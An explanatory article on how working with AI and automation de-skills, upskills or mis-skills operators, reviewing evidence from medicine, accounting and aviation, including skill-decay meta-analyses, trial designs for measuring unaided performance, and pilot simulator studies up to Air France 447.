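# How AI changes the skills of the people who operate it, and what training they are owed

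## What does it mean to be skilled, de-skilled or upskilled by AI?

People who work with an AI system may learn new skills from it, lose skills they had, or never acquire skills that earlier workers learned on the job. These changes matter for safety wherever a person has to check the system's output or take over when it fails. Much of the research comes from aviation, medicine and industrial control rooms, and AI researchers have written little on the subject. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the loss of skill.

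An operator works with an AI system and acts on, checks or overrides its output. The developer designs the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or airline, puts it to use and employs or directs the operators.

### One job, before and after

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) compares a senior doctor with a student on the first day of an emergency rotation. Each sees a middle-aged patient with new chest pain, a case the doctor has probably seen hundreds of times. Without AI, both question and examine the patient and draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, but they work at very different speeds. The student's list is poor, and a senior colleague corrects it.

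Now suppose the hospital brings in a language model. The doctor types in the findings, the model returns a list in seconds, and the doctor strikes out an item or adds one and orders tests. Five things can happen to the people in that department.

Skilling means giving operators the new skills they need to work with the AI system. The doctors have to learn what to enter, which patients the model handles badly, and how to judge a fluent list that may be wrong. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, calls that last ability "AI critical appraisal", which means testing an output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and one's own reasoning.

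De-skilling is an operator's loss of a skill through disuse. The senior doctor who has not built a list alone for two years may now do it slowly and leave gaps. Tsim and colleagues consider this the easiest kind of skill failure to see, since earlier assessments show what the doctor could once do.

Upskilling is a gain in what the operator can do, including without the AI system. A doctor has upskilled if she lists possible diagnoses before comparing them with the model's, and afterwards recognises a rare condition unaided. Better results while using the model are not enough to show upskilling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that a person working with an AI system is often more capable than before but may be less capable alone, though the field evidence for that loss is thin and contested.

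Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI system did the work through which people used to learn it. A student who has relied on the model for that work from the first day has no skill to lose, and so shows no decline. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition". Tsim and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of it in medical trainees yet. It is also not always harmful. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from Ke and colleagues, in which surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to operate without it and do not need to.

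Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or knowledge from the AI system's errors. If the model regularly ranks one dangerous cause too low, the student may learn to do the same, and will feel they have learned something. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that this can happen at any stage of a career, whenever someone accepts faulty output without checking it.

One person can undergo several of these changes at once. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, the tools often weakened people's skills while giving them new information or saving them time. Some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of the job without AI. These fears do not measure lost skill, and they could equally be a sign of never-skilling, in which a person never learns the skill at all.

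### Behaviour while the tool is on

De-skilling is a change in the person that lasts after the AI tool is switched off. It is often confused with automation bias and over-reliance, which describe how somebody works while using the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Over-reliance is depending on the AI system so much that the operator can no longer oversee it.

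Suppose two doctors both accept a wrong list from the model on Monday, and on Tuesday the model is down. One of them writes a good list by hand, so Monday's mistake came from haste or misplaced trust, and this doctor needs more time or a clearer warning. The other can't write a good list alone, may have lost the skill or never had it, and needs practice. A doctor can also be right to distrust the model and still be unable to do any better without it.

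The two doctors differ in their unaided performance, which is how well an operator does the task when the AI system is off or absent. Measuring it, and finding a fair baseline to compare it with, is a separate problem.

Delegating to AI and over-relying on it can still lead to a lasting loss of skill. Tsim and colleagues describe de-skilling as the sum of many acts of delegation, each of which may be sensible and even efficient. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* likewise treats over-reliance as a precursor to de-skilling. This route is plausible, but a study showing that people defer to a machine is evidence only of its first step.

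The medical literature does not always distinguish mis-skilling from automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who abandon a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice as evidence of mis-skilling. By the definitions above, that is automation bias unless the clinician keeps making the same mistake later, without the advice. The same doubt applies to an experiment by Teng and colleagues, which Tsim and colleagues count as direct evidence of mis-skilling. Medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. As Tsim and colleagues describe it, though, the experiment covered a single interaction with the AI system, so it shows how mis-skilling might begin but not whether the students kept the wrong idea.

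### Four kinds of skill

"Skill" is too coarse a word, because automation can take away practice in one ability but not another. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examines what the staff of an automated industrial plant still have to be able to do, and her account yields four kinds of skill.

Manual control is the ability to bring a physical process to the intended state. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who don't practice mostly lose their sense of how far to move a control and when. They then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

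Reasoning about the task means working out what is wrong and choosing what to do. It requires long-term knowledge, which people build only by acting on it and seeing the result, and retrieve well only if they use it often. It also requires a continually updated picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that staff who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the chest-pain case, nearly all the skill at stake is this kind of reasoning.

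Monitoring means noticing when the system has gone wrong. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also know how the system should behave, so they need some of the knowledge that the automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

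Taking over means switching from watching to doing. Bainbridge treats it mainly as a situation that requires manual control and reasoning together, but it deserves a separate entry because the switch has its own difficulties. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to act on. Bainbridge also cites Ephrath and Young's observation that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, even when people choose the moment themselves. A pilot could fly well by hand and diagnose problems well in a classroom, and still handle the switch badly.

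### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins her argument about training with designers, who tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The machine does the routine work, while people handle the rare and difficult cases and must monitor the machine.

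However, the routine work also gave operators practice, which kept their timing sharp, their knowledge fresh and their picture of the plant up to date. Without it, a formerly experienced operator may in effect be an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need above-average skill despite having had less practice than average.

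Bainbridge doubts that the operator can even supervise the computer. The company installed it because it decides faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far that assessment can be trusted.

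The first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, and Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants are "riding on their skills", which later generations will not have. A deployer may therefore see years of good results before problems appear. In the terms used above, de-skilling in the first generation is followed by never-skilling in the next. This leads to Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

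The paper is five pages of reasoning, and its evidence is uneven. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none for the claim that physical skills fade without use, though much of her argument depends on it. She also reports contrary findings. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think.

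She also acknowledges limits to her argument. If a plant can shut down cheaply and simply, it should do so automatically, and nobody needs to take over. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no human can help, however skilled. If alarms go off all day, people get plenty of practice. The argument is strongest for a process that must keep running, rarely fails, and leaves just enough time for a person to make a difference, such as an aircraft in flight.

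How far this argument applies to current AI is less certain. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model's wrong list looks just like a right one, so the doctor needs monitoring skills with every patient, not only in a rare emergency. Frequent errors could in principle keep the doctor in practice, as frequent alarms do in a plant, but only if the doctor notices them.

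### Braverman and the older meaning

The word "de-skilling" had a different meaning before safety researchers took it up. An encyclopedia entry, *de-skilling*, treats it as shorthand for the thesis of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), by the American writer and former metalworker Harry Braverman. Braverman argued that modern management separates the planning of work from its execution and keeps the planning for itself, "to ensure management control and to cheapen the worker". He was concerned with power and pay, because workers become easy to replace when their employer takes the skill out of their jobs. Safety researchers are concerned with whether a particular person can still catch an error or take over, and the victim of a failure is often a patient or a passenger. Either problem can occur without the other. A well-paid surgeon with full control over the work can lose a skill that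 no employer set out to remove. It is also possible for a factory to strip a job of all craft without endangering anyone.

### The AI Levels

How much practice an operator loses depends partly on how much the system does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale for this, called the AI Levels. The scale starts at Level 1 in the second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning (2024), but a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also lists a Level 0.

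| AI Level | What the AI system does | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Helps the operator take in or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose, as with a suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the operator's direction, as in an automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Full |
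| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, as a virtual co-pilot would, while the operator can still intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, as in a fleet of drones whose supervisor can end one flight after an alert | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | Not applicable |

A system has a single level, set by the most it can do, even if it does less in some phases of a flight. The second issue of the guidance, now in force, covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

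The scale ranks authority rather than the risk to skills. If this aviation scale were applied to a hospital, the chest-pain model would sit at Level 1B, because the doctor makes every decision and has full authority. Yet a student could go through a whole rotation at that level without learning to diagnose. The skills affected change further up the scale. Level 1B mostly affects reasoning. At Level 2 the machine also acts, so operators get less practice at manual control, and monitoring and taking over become a larger part of the job. At Level 3A the operator waits for an alert, which is very close to the position Bainbridge described. EASA accepts in its conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and in its guidance it asks developers to state, at the design stage, what training and skills they assume operators have.

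### Safety management

An organisation that takes skill loss seriously needs a standing process for dealing with it. In aviation, that process is the safety management system, which organisations use to find hazards, rate and reduce risks, check that their measures work and train their staff.

A hospital might apply this to its emergency department by first recording "doctors cannot diagnose chest pain reliably without the model" as a hazard, alongside faulty equipment and short staffing. It estimates how often the model is down or wrong, and how badly a patient could suffer. It then picks a measure, such as requiring junior doctors to write their own list before they open the model's, or giving everyone recurrent training, which means training and testing at fixed intervals after qualifying. Some months later the hospital tests its doctors with the model switched off, and changes the measure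 if the results are poor. It has to keep doing this for as long as the model is in use, because the developer will update the model and the doctors who trained before it arrived will retire.

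## How does working with AI change unaided ability?

A hospital that tests its doctors without AI may find that they diagnose less well than they used to. The likely reasons are that they have had less practice, they no longer find out whether their own judgement was right, they are making less effort, or a skill they no longer use has decayed. These causes often occur together, but they don't all need the same remedy.

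### Practice, feedback and effort

When an AI system does a task, the operator loses the practice of doing it. A doctor who used to write thirty lists of possible diagnoses a week and now reads thirty written by AI is practising a different skill. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that even highly experienced auditors can lose skill when software takes over the detailed work that kept them expert.

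Working with AI can also deprive people of feedback on their own judgment. A doctor learns by settling on a diagnosis and then finding out whether it was right. If she reads the model's list of diagnoses first, she may never form her own, and the test results then show her only whether the model was right. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites earlier reviews that link skill loss to missing or poor feedback, but does not test the link itself.

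Operators may also try less hard once they are used to having help. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo reports that researchers who studied colonoscopy suggested constant exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Such a doctor may still have the skill, but her unaided score falls, and a single test cannot distinguish her from a colleague who has forgotten how to do the task.

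### How fast unused skill decays

Skills also decay from disuse alone. Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results from about fifty articles on this decay. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test straight after training, went for some time without practising, and took the test again. The effect size, d, is the change in average score from the first test to the second, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so a d of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation.

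| Time without practice | Effect size (d) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

The overall average is −0.95, a large loss. Longer gaps tend to go with more loss, but not consistently. People seem to have lost less after one to three months than after a week, which is unlikely to reflect how people forget. The rows come from different studies of different tasks, and the last row rests on only three results.

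Some of the paper's statements about these figures are also unreliable. The abstract gives −1.4 for gaps of more than a year, but the table gives −1.27. The discussion says that after such a gap the average participant performed at "less than 92% of their performance level" before it. This misreads the statistic. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 means that the average participant after the gap scored lower than about 92% of participants had before it, but it does not show what fraction of the skill is left.

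People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions (d = −1.15), than on physical tasks, which involve strength or coordination (−0.75). They also lost far more when studies measured accuracy (−1.00) than when they measured speed (−0.32). These results are worrying for diagnosis, a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most. Arthur and colleagues counted rehearsal as practice and left out studies that involved it, so the results don't reflect any benefit people might get from rehearsing a mental task in their heads.

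An operator who uses an AI tool every day differs from these participants, who stopped practising entirely. About 88% of the results also come from laboratory studies. A senior doctor has decades of experience and still reads and corrects lists, which may preserve part of her skill. She probably loses it more slowly, though the meta-analysis cannot show how much more slowly.

Long experience may protect a worker's unaided ability through overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after first getting it right. A trainee who needs ten attempts to do a task without error and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. The extra attempts may make the task more automatic, provide more feedback and reduce stress at a later test. Arthur and colleagues say overlearning is apparently the most important influence on retention, but they base this on earlier reviews. The effect was weak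 in their own data, though this was a poor test because only 30 of the results came with any information on overlearning and the amounts varied little. They report that a meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found a moderate benefit. If the protection is real, juniors who start working with AI as soon as they qualify are at greater risk than their seniors.

There is now much more evidence on skills with a physical component. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which grew out of Tatel's 2023 dissertation, combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month of disuse and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

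Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis using only older studies of physical skills. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with 1.01 in the table above. The sudden early loss may therefore come mostly from tasks that depend on knowledge and reasoning, although the two analyses also used different sets of studies. In Tatel's full data, the length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy loss between studies, so a deployer cannot use the average to set a date for retraining. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse. It is well established that unused skills decay, but the rate varies greatly from task to task.

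### An accounting firm loses its software

Losing skills can also lead to further skill loss. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm in northern Europe that they call AccComp, and first reported the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The firm's accountants had to track how clients' buildings, machines and cars lost value, under accounting rules and tax rules that often conflict. When AccComp changed its accounting system in 2008, it added software for this task. The software did the work almost perfectly, though it was not AI.

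An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software produced a finished tax report. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. They submitted the reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the software suggested. Such questions became rare because the reports contained so few errors, so the accountants lost feedback as well as practice. One employee attended outside training on the changing tax rules and taught the others, but another accountant recalled often not paying attention.

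In 2015, after seven years, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that could not do this work. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and nobody had done so since the switch. One accountant said they hadn't even known it needed doing. The employee with the outside training had left, and AccComp had to call in the old software's developer to correct the accounts.

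Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two feedback loops. In the first, an accountant who relies on the software becomes complacent and pays less attention, so her skill fades. The task then becomes harder for her, and she relies on the software even more. In the second, good results make training seem unnecessary to managers, who stop insisting on it, and the accountants pay even less attention, with none of this visible while the software works.

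The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, many of them looking back over several years, and AccComp never tested its accountants' skills. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points of the task, so part of this "skill erosion" was never-skilling. Even so, the accounts did contain errors, which show that an organisation can go years without noticing that it has lost a skill.

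AccComp slowly recovered. The accountants studied old files and tax law, worked out the software's logic from its spreadsheets, and attended training that managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

### Measuring the skilling effect

AccComp discovered its loss by accident. Measuring such a loss deliberately requires something to compare the operators with. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the skilling effect at time t, written λ_t, as follows:

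λ_t = (average unaided performance at time t after a history of assistance) − (average unaided performance at time t with no such history)

λ_t is negative if people do worse without the AI system than they would have done had they never used it, and positive if they do better. Both averages refer to the same people, in one case after using the system and in the other after never using it. Only one of these can happen, so researchers need a comparison group to stand in for the other.

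Suppose a hospital gives the diagnostic model to a random half of its junior doctors. It then scores all the junior doctors on the percentage of cases in which their list of possible diagnoses includes the right one. The numbers here are invented.

| | At the start | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors given the model, with it on | 80 | 88 |
| Doctors given the model, with it off | 70 | 72 |
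| Doctors never given the model | 70 | 76 |

The doctors now score 88 with the model, up from 80, but their score without it has fallen from 76 to 72. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, describes people in this position as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

A hospital with no comparison group would see only that its doctors' unaided score had risen from 70 to 72. It might conclude that the model had taught them something. The mistake becomes clear when the change is split into two parts:

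72 − 70 = (72 − 76) + (76 − 70) = −4 + 6

The −4 is the skilling effect, and the +6 is what the doctors would have gained anyway from a year's experience. A simple before-and-after comparison measures only their sum. Wang and Baiocchi note that performance can also change because the mix of patients changes or resources become scarce. The error can also go the other way, since unaided scores could fall if patients became harder to diagnose, even though nobody had lost any skill. A before-and-after comparison gives λ_t only if nothing else that affects performance has changed, which is unlikely in a hospital over a whole year.

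The doctors in this example improved by two points when they could have improved by six. Wang and Baiocchi take any negative λ_t to suggest deskilling, but these doctors lost no skill, so their case is closer to never-skilling. Distinguishing the two requires both a test at the start and a comparison group.

Some trials switch the AI system on or off at random for each patient. They can't show how the system changes unaided ability, because every doctor soon has a history of assistance and no doctors are left for comparison who have never used it. A trial can measure that change by randomly assigning doctors to have the system or not, withdrawing it from some of those who have it, and comparing their unaided performance with that of doctors who never had it.

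Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, the stepped "double wedge" trial. Some people have the AI system throughout, some never have it, some start using it at randomly assigned times, and others stop at randomly assigned times. Researchers estimate λ_t by subtracting the average score of people who have not yet had any assistance from the average score of people whose assistance stops at time t. With five time points, this takes at least ten people, one for each possible schedule, and a useful trial would need many more because each comparison uses only some of them. The method also assumes that the AI system stays the same during the trial and that one doctor's use of it does not affect another's decisions. Both assumptions are doubtful in a hospital where developers update the software and colleagues swap advice.

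Few researchers have looked for changes in unaided ability. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system.

Even an exact value of λ_t would not show why performance had changed. A doctor who scores badly on her first day without the model may have forgotten how to diagnose, or may just be out of the habit of concentrating. If her score recovers within days, lasting loss of skill is a less likely explanation. Researchers can check for this recovery in the double wedge trial, because people whose assistance stops work without it until the trial ends.

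### A mathematical model of dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict how skill loss builds up over time. They use a pair of differential equations. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to the AI system, also from 0 to 1. Capability changes as follows:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

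The part before the minus sign is learning, which happens at rate α. It requires practice, so it stops when people delegate everything (D = 1). It also requires some existing skill, although the small constant ε allows very slow learning from nothing. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, at rate β, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation has its own equation:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

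People delegate more when the AI system's capability (K) exceeds their own (H), and also because others do. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. As at AccComp, people who delegate lose skill, and people with less skill delegate more.

The equations have two stable end points as long as K is below 1. In one, people keep full capability and delegate nothing, and in the other they lose all capability and delegate everything. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to about 0.16 at K = 0.90, with the steepest drop near K = 0.85. Making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average capability at K = 0.90 to only about 0.31.

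How far to trust these results depends on how well the equations describe real people. Park and colleagues estimated β from four published findings:

| Setting | Decline | Period | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline flying | 38% | About 240 months | 0.002 per month |

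Park and colleagues report that these rates differ by a factor of about 25, and take this to show that some skills last longer than others. But they divided a rate per session by a rate per month. The colonoscopy rate converts to about 0.085 per month, more than 40 times the rate for airline flying.

A more basic problem is that each rate is calculated from a single observation, using the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/t. One adjustable number can always match one observation exactly, so the four fits are no evidence for the equations, and a straight line would fit just as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates have zero degrees of freedom.

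The formula also assumes that people delegated everything throughout, but the colonoscopy doctors had AI only on some days. The figures for decline are rough too. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, not a 38% fall in ability. The 30% comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The school figure compares students with a control group, so it measures a shortfall in learning and may not involve any forgetting.

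A larger test uses 102 average scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of school pupils, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the capability equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in mathematics scores. This is more demanding than fitting one point, but much else changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022, and Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish cause. Gradual changes in scores also cannot confirm a sudden collapse near K = 0.85, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

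Their boldest prediction is that lost capability hardly ever returns, and that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. AccComp's accountants were regaining their skills within about two years, after seven years of reliance. The prediction concerns a whole society with almost no skill left, whereas AccComp could still turn to courses, tax literature and outside consultants, so this case does not refute it. But the case does suggest that recovery depends heavily on whether anyone else still has the skill and can teach it.

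## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, which makes aviation the longest test of whether it weakens skill. In a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets engine power. A flight management computer follows the route that the pilots enter before departure, and an alerting system warns of faults. Pilots who switch off the autopilot often keep the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer. Flying on raw data means using only the basic instruments, without those bars.

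AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 80% of 151 respondents thought basic manual and cognitive flying skills decline from lack of practice. In simulator tests, some skills have lasted much better than others.

### Which skills lasted

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether the same is true of airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to machines.

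Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, volunteered to spend about five hours in a NASA simulator. They flew parts of a route on autopilot, parts by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and parts by hand on raw data. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

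The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, although only two of the sixteen said they ever practised on raw data. While descending towards the airport, they missed 8% of their speed assignments on autopilot and 15% on raw data, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worst when they mixed hand flying with automation. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 when they worked the throttles themselves. Casner and colleagues saw similar speed errors during the descent, and suggest that pilots may not understand the autothrottle well when they use it without the autopilot.

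The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand flying. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacon, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 |
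| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots, and gave them three instrument faults. Nearly everyone remarked that something was wrong, but five of the 16 never compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. In another test every airspeed indicator was wrong, and 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. (A stall is the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.) Half the pilots set off the warning at least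 four times. Those who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than the rest.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so missed the practice that close monitoring would have given them. But with sixteen pilots, the correlation could equally mean that some were less attentive that day.

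The study had no comparison group and no earlier test. Its evidence of skill loss is that experienced pilots, who remembered being well trained, could no longer do things their training had covered. Navigating by beacon may also be harder than holding a speed. The result is more credible because it matches both the 1971 experiment and the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which unused cognitive skills faded more than physical ones.

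### How much recent practice matters

Manual flying skill does seem to fade when researchers measure it more finely. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a short-haul airline. Each flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots good and 22% tolerable but weak, although none had failed the licence check just beforehand.

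The pilots' total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure of how well they flew, but their recent practice at flying by hand correlated with some. In the past month they had flown an average of three approaches by hand, with a range from none to ten. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed (r = −0.44 between manual approaches and variation in speed, after allowing for total hours), and recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control. It had no significant correlation with how closely pilots held the path to the runway. Ebbatson used 74 measures, of which about four would be expected to look significant by chance. Twelve were significant, and in all twelve more practice went with smoother or more accurate flying.

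Pilots partly choose when to switch off the autopilot, so those who already fly well by hand may simply do it more often. Work schedules offer a better comparison, because a long-haul pilot makes few landings whatever his or her preference. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

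| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In one study, long-haul and short-haul captains and first officers all flew a raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or years since flight school. Comparing the four groups helps separate the effect of practice from that of age, since the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains but landed far less often.

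In an earlier study by the same research group, 7 of 27 long-haul captains flew outside the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*). All of these pilots had four simulator sessions a year.

The main weakness of this comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots is that each group flew its own aircraft. The long-haul Airbus A340 is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, and although Airbus designed them to handle alike, some of the difference between the groups may come from the aircraft. Both fleets are also highly automated, so the comparison is between pilots who land often and pilots who land rarely. Long-haul pilots would land only a few times a month even in an old-fashioned cockpit. An experiment by Veillette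 (1995), which Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the effect of automation. Pilots used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots who were not.

These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to, because the two studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded an error on the final approach only when the needle showing the pilot's position reached the end of its scale, whereas the German researchers measured every small departure from the path. A pilot can be noticeably rusty by the German measure and still make no error by Casner's. A study by Gillen is harder to reconcile with Casner's. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, it tested 30 pilots from US airlines. Haslbeck and Kirchner report that these pilots flew below certification standard and overrated their own ability. Together, the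 studies suggest that basic control of the aircraft lasts well, precise control needs recent practice, and navigation, cross-checking and fault diagnosis are the skills most likely to fade.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Shortly after two in the morning, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings went wrong, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode with less protection against a stall.

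The copilots had to recognise that they had lost their airspeed readings, follow the procedure for that failure and keep the aircraft steady by hand. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, but neither copilot worked out what was happening. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone aboard died.

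The BEA lists failures of both manual control and reasoning: the pilots made control inputs that upset the flight path, did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the right procedure, and did not diagnose the stall. A plausible explanation is that automation had eroded their skills. Their recent flying is consistent with this, since the captain had made only three landings in the previous 30 days and the copilot in the left seat two, much like the long-haul pilots in Munich.

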